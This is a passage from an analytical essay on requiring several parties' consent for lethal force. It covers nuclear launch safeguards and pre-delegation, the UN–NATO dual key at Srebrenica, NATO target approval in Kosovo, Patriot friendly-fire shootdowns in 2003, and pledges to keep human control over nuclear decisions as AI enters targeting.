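All of these approvers serve on the same submarine under the same captain, and they share whatever news it has received, or the lack of it. Two Minuteman crews also receive the same message, but neither commands the other, and a persuasive officer in one bunker can't easily win over the crew in another. Requiring agreement within one crew stops a lone officer from launching, but it is weaker protection against a mistaken belief that the whole crew holds.

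An outside code can make up for this. Since 1997 every US submarine missile has had a lock that needs such a code, which comes with the launch order. Until the Pentagon finished fitting these locks, a US crew that had lost contact with its commanders was technically able to launch. Britain has chosen not to use such locks. Its defence ministry argued in 2007 that submarines did not need them because so many people have to act together.

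Submarines can wait because an enemy has great trouble finding them, but they may outlast everyone with the authority to give them orders. Blair estimates that submarines could stay on patrol for months after a nuclear war began, while the US command network would probably collapse within minutes or, at most, hours.

Since 1972, each British prime minister has written letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if the government no longer exists. These *letters of last resort* are a written form of pre-delegation. Lewis and Tertrais list options that officials have put to past prime ministers: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Only the third leaves the decision to the captain. With the first two, the prime minister decides in advance, without knowing who would attack or why.

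Because the letters are secret, an enemy must allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has forbidden it. The weak point comes before anyone opens the safe, when the captain has to conclude from silence that the government has gone, because a failed radio link can cause the same silence.

### Commanders with authority in advance

American presidents once gave similar authority to generals and admirals. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 he had authorised certain senior commanders to respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try. Warning systems were poor and communications were slow, so requiring the president's approval might have prevented any response.

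In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that under these instructions, a subordinate who faced substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Orders codenamed "Furtherance" provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of the two countries had attacked. In 1968, President Lyndon Johnson had these orders rewritten to remove automatic elements and to require a conventional response to a conventional attack.

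Accounts differ on how much delegated authority remained after that. Lewis and Tertrais describe a narrow authority, lasting until 1992, for the joint US–Canadian air defence command to use low-yield defensive weapons over its own territory and waters after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. Blair describes a much broader delegation, in which every president from Eisenhower to Reagan left launch authority with senior commanders, who passed it down to admirals and generals two ranks below the top. He adds that President Bill Clinton ended the practice in about 1993, but the codes stayed distributed among military headquarters. Kehler attributes the retreat from delegation to its risks outweighing its benefits, which better warning and communications had reduced.

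Pre-delegation also weakened the checks further down the chain of command. Blair notes that launch crews could not have told whether an order came from the president, a general with proper authority, or a general without it, because the message would have looked the same.

Russia's Perimetr system lets duty officers send launch orders by special rockets, but only if leaders have switched the system on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and contact with the political and military leadership has failed. Requiring all three conditions is safer than relying on lost contact alone, since a broken cable can cut contact without any nuclear explosion.

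### What happened aboard B-59

The best-known story of an approver preventing nuclear war is about a submarine that had lost contact. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers cornered the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was on board with the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. In the popular version, all three had to agree before the crew could fire the torpedo, and only Arkhipov refused.

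The evidence for this is thin and rests largely on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, which appeared in a Russian journalist's book forty years later. Orlov remembered Savitsky losing his temper and ordering the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, then calming down, consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and deciding to surface. He described no vote. In 1997, Arkhipov himself placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when US aircraft dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them. He feared that a captain might take this for an attack and dive to fight.

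Other veterans of the flotilla have disputed Orlov's story. Some recalled that only Moscow could release the torpedo, while others recalled being told they could use it if the Americans holed the hull. The three-officer rule comes from later retellings, which usually explain that the captain needed the political officer's consent and that Arkhipov's position made him the third approver. If so, the submarine had a third approver only because Arkhipov, a staff officer, happened to be travelling on it, and the other submarines in the flotilla had two.

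Arkhipov may well have calmed a captain who was under terrible strain. If so, he was an adviser whom the captain respected, and advice from a man of equal rank can matter a great deal, but his influence is not good evidence for a quorum of three.

### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has served on the National Security Council staff, calls the tension behind all these designs the *always/never dilemma*. Nuclear forces must always launch when the proper authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Measures that support one requirement tend to weaken the other. The two requirements resemble avoiding missed actions and wrong approvals, but they concern only whether someone with authority ordered the launch, so a strike that a president orders because of a false alarm satisfies both.

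The Minuteman design does well by this standard. Two votes and an outside code protect "never", while the spare centres, the override and the aircraft protect "always". Its weakness is that an enemy knows where the silos are, so the surest way to protect "always" is to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, said that this pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The warning crews are under pressure too. According to Blair, the crews in the two most frightening false alarms took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the three the procedure allowed, and their superiors dismissed them on the spot.

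Submarines relieve that pressure but make the choice between "always" and "never" starker. A submarine that needs an outside code cannot launch if the commanders who would send it are dead, even if they would have wanted it to. If everything needed to launch is on board, the crew can retaliate after their government has been destroyed, but only their discipline prevents an unauthorised launch. The United States requires an outside code, and tries to ensure that its submarines can still launch when ordered by keeping aircraft that can relay the order after the enemy has destroyed the ground stations. Britain keeps everything needed to launch on board.

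"Always" is easier to test than "never", because a force can rehearse launches. US crews carry out simulated launches, and Strategic Command requires estimates of the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the command does not combine this probability with its figures for weapon reliability, so the overall chance that an order would succeed is unknown. "Never" is harder still to measure, because decades without an unauthorised launch are consistent with either a negligible or a modest risk.

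### Keeping AI out of the decision

Governments have begun to promise that a human will still approve any use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second pledge matters because China joined it, but it is narrower, covering the decision and not the information behind it. The two leaders did not define human control or agree on how to check it, and Biden left office two months later. The pledge is only a political statement, so either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

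US law has moved in the same direction. The defence act of December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next act, which was still before Congress in early December. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as a bipartisan group of lawmakers had proposed in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

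A rule that only requires a human to make the decision would be easy to obey and might change little. Suppose software reports that an attack is under way and recommends one of the ready-made options, and the president has six minutes to respond. The president makes the decision, which satisfies the Lima statement and the Senate text. But the president has only the software's report to go on, like the officer whose only evidence about the parked vehicle is the drone's label, and there is no later approver to catch a mistake.

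## Air strikes that needed several parties' consent: Bosnia 1993–95 and Kosovo 1999

In the air wars over Bosnia and Kosovo, several parties had to agree that a strike was a good idea, and each had different things at stake. Missile crews, by contrast, check that an order is genuine but are not asked whether it is wise.

The Bosnian war began in April 1992. The United Nations sent a lightly armed peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, and in 1993 the Security Council declared Sarajevo, Srebrenica and four other towns "safe areas". UNPROFOR was supposed to deter attacks on them. The Secretary-General at the time thought this would take about 34,000 troops, but the Council authorised 7,600, and NATO aircraft were meant to make up the difference. The fullest account of how this arrangement worked is *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a UN report by Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General. He had run the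 UN's peacekeeping department for much of the war, and counts himself among the officials who were reluctant to bomb.

### The dual key

In August 1993 Bosnian Serb forces were about to cut the last government-held road out of Sarajevo, and NATO threatened air strikes. Some members wanted to strike "at times and places of NATO's choosing". UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali objected because the UN was responsible for the safety of its people on the ground. On 9 August NATO's Council approved a compromise that became known as the *dual key*. Boutros-Ghali had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, each air strike needed the agreement of both the UN's Force Commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, so a strike could not go ahead if either stayed silent.

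The UN also distinguished *air strikes*, which could hit targets far from any fighting, from *close air support*, which protected UN troops under attack. Close air support needed the approval of Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's Special Representative, who was based in Zagreb.

NATO hoped to use air power to force the Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo, while the UN feared for its scattered peacekeepers. UN headquarters listed four grounds for using air power: self-defence, bombardment of a safe area, an armed incursion into one, and obstruction of UN troops or aid convoys. The Force Commander wanted to keep the exact threshold secret, arguing that the warring parties would otherwise attack just below it. Secrecy made sense as deterrence, but it also left every officer who handled a request free to decide that the threshold had not been reached.

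The first request came on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank fired close to French peacekeepers at Bihac. The approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked. A month later, at Gorazde, the procedure worked twice in two days, and each time the Serb bombardment stopped. The Serbs then took about 150 UN personnel hostage. On 16 April they shot down a NATO aircraft. According to NATO commanders, the UN had asked the pilot to make several passes to confirm that a tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander announced that he would no longer approve attacks on tactical targets like this one, only on strategic ones. Each side's caution had put the other's people in danger, and both now had a reason to refuse approval.

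A key also gave its holder a say in the size of a strike. In November 1994 NATO wanted to destroy the airfield at Udbina, from which Serb aircraft were attacking Bihac. The UN agreed only to an attack on the runway, which spared the aircraft.

By 1995 UN officials were divided. According to the National Security Archive, Akashi and the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, insisted on neutrality, while Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, who commanded UNPROFOR in Bosnia, argued for firmer action. In early May Akashi refused Smith's request for air strikes. He approved strikes on ammunition bunkers on 25 and 26 May, after Serb forces had ignored an ultimatum. The Serbs killed 71 people with a single shell in Tuzla, and by the afternoon of 26 May more than 400 UN personnel were hostages or trapped. Akashi then told Smith that the safety of the mission's personnel temporarily took priority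 over its mandate. According to the researcher Florence Hartmann in FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, UN commanders could only recommend air strikes from late May until late July, because political leaders had taken over the power to authorise them.

### Six days at Srebrenica

Srebrenica was an enclave in eastern Bosnia, surrounded by Serb forces, with a Dutch battalion inside. A request for close air support went from the battalion to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to UNPROFOR in Sarajevo, Zagreb, and finally NATO. Only Zagreb could give the UN's consent, but any of the lower headquarters could stop a request. The Serb attack began early on 6 July 1995.

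| Request, July 1995 | How far it got | Why no timely strike followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 13:00–14:00, after tank fire hit an observation post | Tuzla approved it; Sarajevo stopped it | The chief of staff in Sarajevo thought air power was a last resort |
| 8 July, early afternoon, with the same post under fire | Sarajevo | He preferred to withdraw the post's crew |
| 10 July, morning (sources disagree on whether the battalion made it) | Unknown | No written record |
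| 10 July, about 19:00, with Serb infantry above the town | Zagreb | Janvier decided to wait for daylight |
| 11 July, from 07:45 | Zagreb approved it at 12:17 | The bombs fell at 14:40, after Serb troops had entered the town |

The officer who discouraged the first two requests believed that Janvier's criteria were very restrictive, and his superiors in Zagreb seem to have agreed. Paperwork played no part in either failure. He and two of those superiors were Dutch, so this wasn't a case of one nation being careless with another's soldiers. Officers in both headquarters also wrongly thought that the Serbs wanted only the southern edge of the enclave, and more signatures from the same headquarters would not have exposed that error.

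Because staff in Sarajevo informally discouraged the requests, officials in Zagreb had nothing to decide. On 9 July an aide correctly told Akashi that no request had arrived. The next day a UN official briefed the Security Council without mentioning the refusals, which nobody at headquarters in New York seems to have known about. He also wrongly told the Council that government fighters, rather than Serb forces, had fired on a Dutch armoured vehicle. Filtering requests spares senior officers effort, but here it also hid from them that the battalion was asking for help.

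These early refusals may have mattered most. Documents obtained later from Serb sources suggest that the attack began with limited aims, and that the commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing more easily than they expected. Serb officials from the area said the same, and added that the Serbs went on when they judged that UNPROFOR would not or could not stop them.

The evening of 10 July is harder to classify, because a general less reluctant than Janvier might also have held back the aircraft. The UN had warned the Serbs that it would call in aircraft if they attacked a blocking position held by Dutch troops, and Janvier accepted that they had done so. The aircraft were an hour away and could fly at night. Janvier said there were no targets, but one of his staff replied that they had identified two tanks and artillery. He had the Dutch defence minister consulted, and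 the Dutch government appears to have answered that it would accept his decision even if the Serbs retaliated against their Dutch captives. Janvier still chose to wait, because the pilots might hit their own side in the dark. He had some backing from the Dutch commander in Srebrenica, who reported that air support would not be useful at that moment but that he wanted it ready by 06:00.

Most of the harm from the procedure came the next morning. The Dutch troops believed that large air strikes would begin automatically at about 06:50, and took shelter in their bunkers. At midnight, their commander had told the town's leaders that NATO would strike if the Serbs had not withdrawn by 06:00, and had advised the town's fighters to keep away from the front line. Higher headquarters had not ordered automatic strikes. They were waiting to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack, while the Dutch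 were waiting for the strikes to begin.

The battalion sent a request at 07:45. It did not reach Sarajevo until about 10:00, possibly because a staff officer in Tuzla thought it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax lines were down. Sarajevo asked for more targets and forwarded the request 45 minutes later. Akashi signed at 12:17. By then the aircraft, which had been in the air since 06:00, had gone back to Italy to refuel. A Serb flag went up in the town at 14:07, and two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40.

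Almost seven hours passed between the request and the bombs, but little of that delay was due to the form or the fax lines. The Serbs did not resume their attack until about 11:00, and Zagreb had held the form that Akashi signed since 9 July. Officials there regarded it as a standing request and needed only word that the attack had resumed. The decision to make consent depend on a new attack did more harm. If Zagreb had approved strikes on any Serb forces still inside the enclave at 06:00, as the Dutch commander thought it had, the aircraft would have had permission to strike while they were overhead. That same morning, Akashi told his staff that he had declined Boutros-Ghali's offer to let him order air strikes himself.

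After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to shell the refugees and kill their Dutch captives. The Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the attacks, and Akashi thought he had no choice. He defended the decision by saying that the troops' safety was paramount (Reuters, 1995). The Netherlands held neither key, but it had a veto in practice because its soldiers' lives were at risk.

Serb forces then murdered thousands of the enclave's men and boys. In November 1999 the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from Srebrenica as missing. Nobody can say whether earlier strikes would have saved them, but Annan concludes that the UN did not make full use of the one deterrent it had. He writes that officials held back because they feared entering the war without a mandate, losing control once they had approved strikes, disrupting aid to civilians, and provoking reprisals against peacekeepers.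 He found no evidence for the rumour that Janvier had promised the Serbs an end to air strikes in return for the hostages.

### The UN key changes hands

At a 2015 conference in The Hague, former decision-makers agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). That is fair, but seven weeks after Srebrenica fell, the UN and NATO launched a large air campaign that still required both organisations' consent.

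Ministers from the countries involved met in London on 21 July 1995 and warned that an attack on Gorazde would bring a "substantial and decisive response". On 25 July NATO's Council authorised air strikes to defend the town for as long as UN and NATO commanders jointly thought necessary, including against troops massing nearby. On 1 August it extended the arrangement to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac. Akashi complained that this made air strikes practically automatic, but Boutros-Ghali supported the Council and immediately delegated the UN's authority to Janvier, which took Akashi out of the decision.

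Their superiors had already agreed that an attack on a safe area deserved air strikes, so the commanders on both sides now had only to judge whether such an attack had taken place. They had also spent two months withdrawing peacekeepers from places where the Serbs could seize them, which weakened the strongest reason for refusing strikes.

On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so the UN key had passed to Smith. He wanted to use it at once, but a detachment of his troops was still driving out of Gorazde through Serb-held territory. He telephoned the Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, to secure their passage, and did not mention that UN experts had traced the round to Serb positions. The troops crossed the border that evening. Smith turned his key at about 20:00, after several conversations with his NATO counterpart,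 Admiral Leighton Smith. He did not consult his UN superiors or any government that had sent troops, and UN headquarters in New York found out six hours later. The strikes began at 03:00 on 30 August.

Chance had a lot to do with this. In July Rupert Smith was on leave, and the staff who remained in Sarajevo stopped the first two requests. In August the more cautious general was away. Passing an absent approver's authority to the next in line keeps the system working, but the stand-in may make the opposite decision. The UN apparently had no rule requiring a stand-in to check with anyone.

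The fear of losing control was partly justified. Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop" the operation. Even so, the UN and NATO paused the bombing on 1 September for talks with Mladic, and Janvier and his NATO counterpart agreed to resume it on 5 September. The range of targets proved harder to control. In 1993 NATO had defined three escalating options: a first strike, attacks on targets connected with a siege, and attacks outside the besieged area. By 6 September the aircraft had exhausted part of the second set of targets around Sarajevo and were bombing as far away as Bosanski Brod, in the far north. UN headquarters asked whether this was the third option, which neither NATO's Council nor the Security Council had approved. NATO suspended the strikes on 14 September, after the Serb leaders accepted terms for Sarajevo.

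Serb retaliation was much lighter than in May. Serb forces shot down one French aircraft and fired a few rounds at UN positions without hurting anyone.

### Kosovo: nineteen governments and a target list

To stop the expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians, NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN's consent. But the alliance decides by consensus, so any of its nineteen members could block a decision in the North Atlantic Council.

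Before the war, the members agreed on a campaign in three phases. Aircraft would first attack air defences, then military targets in Kosovo and in Serbia south of the 44th parallel, some 90 kilometres below Belgrade, and finally targets throughout Yugoslavia. The Council left it to NATO's Secretary General, Javier Solana, to start the campaign. It never formally approved the third phase, but it let the second grow to include much of what the third would have covered.

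The second stage was a review of individual targets. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, describes how political leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved each fixed target. Short could attack tanks and armoured vehicles whenever he thought it appropriate, but he never did think so, because he wanted to put pressure on Slobodan Milosevic and the circle around him. The other fourteen of NATO's nineteen members had consented to kinds of target and had much less influence over particular ones. The five governments had many targets to review, as the list grew from fewer than 200 entries at the start of the war to more than 900 by the end.

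An ally could keep its own aircraft from attacking a target and leave the attack to others. A major ally could also delay an attack by the whole alliance. Human Rights Watch reported that NATO had planned to bomb Serbian state television on 12 April but postponed the attack because France disapproved. NATO bombed the station on 23 April, killing 16 people. The United States kept some missions out of the common system by issuing separate orders for its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles, a freedom no other member had.

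### Commanders against the committee

Short told the Senate that, had the choice been his, he would have "gone for the head of the snake" at the start. *The NATO Way of War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him and explains that some allies wanted to attack only the troops and vehicles carrying out the expulsions, while others thought strategic bombing would bring Milosevic to terms faster. The need for consensus produced a gradual campaign. Admiral Leighton Smith, who had turned the NATO key in Bosnia, called the war "possibly the worst way we employed our military forces in history". The Hoover Institution article that quotes him reports that many officers felt the target approval process was undermining the campaign, but it warns against taking such complaints at face value.

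Official and independent reviews support some of this. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) reports that the need to hold the alliance together led to departures from US military doctrine, which troubled many American commanders. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* calls the campaign a "suboptimal use of air power," prolonged by strategic and operational deficiencies.

Allied vetoes were only one cause of the slow start. Participants in a discussion reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Air War That Was* agreed that consensus-building had severely limited the early targets, and that Western governments had expected Milosevic to give in after a few days of light bombing. Governments that expected a short war had no reason to approve a long target list, and would probably have begun cautiously even if nobody had held a veto.

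Some delays came from inside the air command. Pilots needed approval from the air operations centre, which Short ran, before they could attack certain air defences. Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), RAND's full study, found that this requirement made them miss many chances to hit targets that soon moved or disappeared. They would have missed those chances even if no foreign capital had been involved in the process.

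### Consent to a strike or to a category of strikes

In Kosovo, governments reviewed fixed targets such as bridges one at a time but gave general consent to attacks on mobile targets such as tanks. This division makes sense because only the fixed targets could wait for review. Later in the war, NATO also sent out aircraft with no assigned target, with orders to look for particular classes of target or wait for directions from the operations centre or an airborne controller. In each case, the pilot or controller had to decide whether an object belonged to the approved class.

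Consent to a category of targets can fail when someone has to decide whether a particular target belongs to it. On 14 April 1999, NATO pilots near Djakovica mistook a refugee convoy for a military one and killed about 70 people. All nineteen governments could have approved attacks on military convoys in good conscience, and reviewing this strike in Paris or Rome would have helped little unless the reviewers could see the road better than the pilots could.

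Reviewing each target separately can also fail. On 7 May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Officials checked the target before the attack but missed the error because they, like the CIA, relied on out-of-date information, and their databases showed the embassy at its old address.

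Srebrenica and the Sarajevo campaign are a closer comparison, since the enemy and the two organisations were the same. At Srebrenica, each use of air power needed consent, and the Dutch battalion waited from 6 to 11 July for two bombs. For the Sarajevo campaign, the trigger had been agreed in advance. Commanders turned the second key about nine hours after the market attack, and part of that time went on getting the troops out of Gorazde. The comparison is imperfect because the massacre had changed what governments were willing to do. Prior consent could not have produced that willingness, but once it existed, prior consent meant that commanders did not have to win the argument again during a crisis.

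The drawback is weaker control over borderline targets. In both wars, as aircraft worked through the targets in the approved category, the people running the campaign interpreted its limits more broadly. UN headquarters noticed this within eight days in 1995 but could only ask questions. A government that approves a category of targets therefore needs to define its limits, set when the consent expires, and keep the power to suspend that consent. Pre-delegated nuclear authority carried a similar risk, though with far worse consequences if someone misread the limits.

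### The case for vetoes

The vetoes also held the coalition together. In the Pentagon's review of the war, Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited a cohesive alliance with forcing Milosevic's troops out of Kosovo in 78 days. GAO also notes that the allies stayed united and lost nobody in combat. Short's faster campaign might have ended the war sooner, or it might have split the alliance in the first week, while its aircraft still depended on Italian bases. Milosevic had good reason to hope for a split. Nobody can tell from what happened which would have been the result, but the commanders who complain about the committee tend to assume the coalition would have survived without it.

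The strongest argument for requiring several parties' consent is the safety of each party's troops. Akashi hesitated in 1995 because he was worried about hostages, and the Serbs took hundreds within two days of the strikes he did approve. Governments will not lend soldiers to a mission if someone who bears none of the danger can provoke an attack on those soldiers. But an approver who thinks mainly about the risk to peacekeepers may give too little weight to the people they are supposed to protect. The argument was also much weaker in Kosovo, where NATO had no ground troops fighting and its pilots flew high to avoid Serb fire.

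The evidence that vetoes save civilians is weaker. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in the Kosovo campaign, a low number for 78 days of bombing, and the review of fixed targets may have helped keep it low. Nobody has counted the people who would have died in strikes that governments refused. A longer war also gave Serbian forces more time to drive people from their homes.

### National vetoes today

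Countries have long set limits, called *national caveats*, on where the forces they lend can go and what they can do. In September 1993 the UN's Force Commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to Srebrenica, and the battalion's commander refused on instructions from the Swedish government. Canadian troops had to stay there until the Dutch replaced them in January 1994.

Under NATO's present targeting doctrine, too, a national veto covers only that nation's own forces. One refusal is therefore less likely to lose a target than in 1999, when the larger capitals could block strikes, at least if another ally has a suitable aircraft nearby. An ally that thinks a strike is unlawful can also stay out of it without preventing it. Members with large air forces benefit most, because they need less help from the others. An ally that thinks a strike should not happen at all has to take its objection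 to the Council.

NATO has begun to add AI to this process. In March 2025 it bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, for its operational command, and named targeting as one use. The public announcement did not explain how a nation's veto would apply to targets the software proposed. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI require clear human responsibility but do not specify which nation's officer must exercise it. More detailed rules may exist in classified orders.

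If the software proposes more targets than a national representative can examine, it could store each nation's caveats and never assign a country's aircraft to a kind of target that country had ruled out. This would deal quickly with standing objections, such as a refusal to attack power stations. It would not have helped Rupert Smith on the afternoon of 28 August 1995, when the target was acceptable and the only reason to wait was that a column of his own troops was on a road where a strike would have put them in danger. In such cases, a nation would still need someone who knows where its people are and can hold back a strike that breaks none of the recorded rules.

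## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: one unit cut off and one connected

Commanders in Bosnia took hours or days to decide on a strike, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to decide about an object that a computer has already labelled. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The battery that hit a British Tornado on 22 March had no direct link to its battalion. The battery that hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April was linked to its battalion, but the battalion also mistook the aircraft for a missile.

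### What the computer does and what people decide

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which in 2003 was a van where two soldiers ran the engagement. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and path, classify it as a friendly aircraft, a hostile one or a type of missile, and show it as an icon. The station also sends out a coded radio challenge called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A missing answer doesn't prove that an object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer either.

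The crew watch the icons, can override a classification and decide whether to fire, but they can also leave the system on automatic. One crew reportedly did so on 24 March 2003 while taking cover, and the radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy battery and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's efforts to fit the system to the soldiers who use it. The Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as an anti-aircraft weapon that soldiers operated largely by hand. Successive upgrades automated more of the work, until the crew mainly supervised the system. The designers paid little attention to which tasks this left to people, or to whether people could do them.

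The battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central, oversees the batteries. It normally uses a data link to send each battery IFF codes, a combined picture of the airspace and identifications from other sources, such as radar aircraft. It can also order a battery to prepare to fire. A battery that loses contact with the battalion therefore loses a source of information as well as a possible approver.

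The Patriots' task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 60 Patriot batteries, 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missiles for the Patriots to engage. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false. If software and crews together mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, they would make about four such mistakes alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft.

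### The Tornado and the missing link

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of Royal Air Force jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. When their IFF challenge got no reply, the battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

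The battery was on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. An RAF board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The last column of the table covers whether a full link to the battalion could have removed each factor.

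| Contributory factor | What the board found | Could a full link have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them | Yes, if the battalion had sent criteria based on Iraq's weapons |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | No |
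| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Perhaps, by giving the crew a reason for doubt |
| Operating alone | The crew lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace | Yes |
| The battery's IFF procedures | The station lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | Yes, since the link normally supplies the codes |
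| The aircraft's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Only if another source had identified the aircraft |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the batteries' positions | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | No |

The board thought that a better view of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF broken. The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than their place on the list suggests. The battery was correctly sending challenges in Mode 4, the encrypted signal, and the board thought the Tornado most likely failed to reply because its IFF equipment had lost power. If that failure disabled every mode, the Tornado would not have answered Mode 1 challenges either. The crew needed evidence from a source other than the transponder, such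 as a radar aircraft's record that the Tornado had flown out of Kuwait earlier that night.

The board put the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They may be timing different parts of the engagement, but the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Even a minute was probably too short to check the target with the battalion. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concludes that delays on the relayed voice link made it unlikely that the crew could have done so in time.

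McCarthy points out that the battalion could have read narrower classification criteria over the same slow radio link beforehand, for the crew to type in by hand. Instead, it let the battery operate with one working means of identification because troops at Camp Doha needed protection from missiles. McCarthy could not tell whether the battalion had considered the danger to friendly aircraft.

Without a full link, the crew had less information that night. But a full link would not necessarily have required anyone else's consent to fire, because the rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence. The crew also believed the missile was heading for them, so they felt more pressure to fire at once than a crew protecting someone else would have. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. If it had been a real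 anti-radiation missile, however, it could have destroyed the radar or killed them while they waited.

American investigators attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft than the British board did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, traced the misidentification to the jet's failed transponder. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but faulted the rules.

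The lack of a reported problem had also hidden the Tornado's IFF fault before the aircraft reached Kuwait. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong, which could mean that the transponder had answered or that nobody had checked it. The head of RAF Strike Command afterwards recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, which would mean that the lack of a reported problem no longer counted as a pass.

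### The F/A-18 and the battalion that agreed

Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery identified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft, took it for a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Two interceptors destroyed the aircraft and killed White.

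The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) takes this sequence from Central Command's summary of its investigation. According to the summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Each new report seemed to confirm the last, and nobody in the exchange had a reason to object.

The Post reports that the centre ordered the launch. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC story, quotes the summary more exactly, reporting that the centre ordered the threatened battery to "launch status". The two interceptors were then fired. It is unclear whether the battery's crew still had a decision to make after that order. The investigators found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the summary does not identify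 the steps they missed.

Three groups of soldiers therefore agreed that the F/A-18 was a missile, and at least two of them had their own radar. Their judgements were far from independent:

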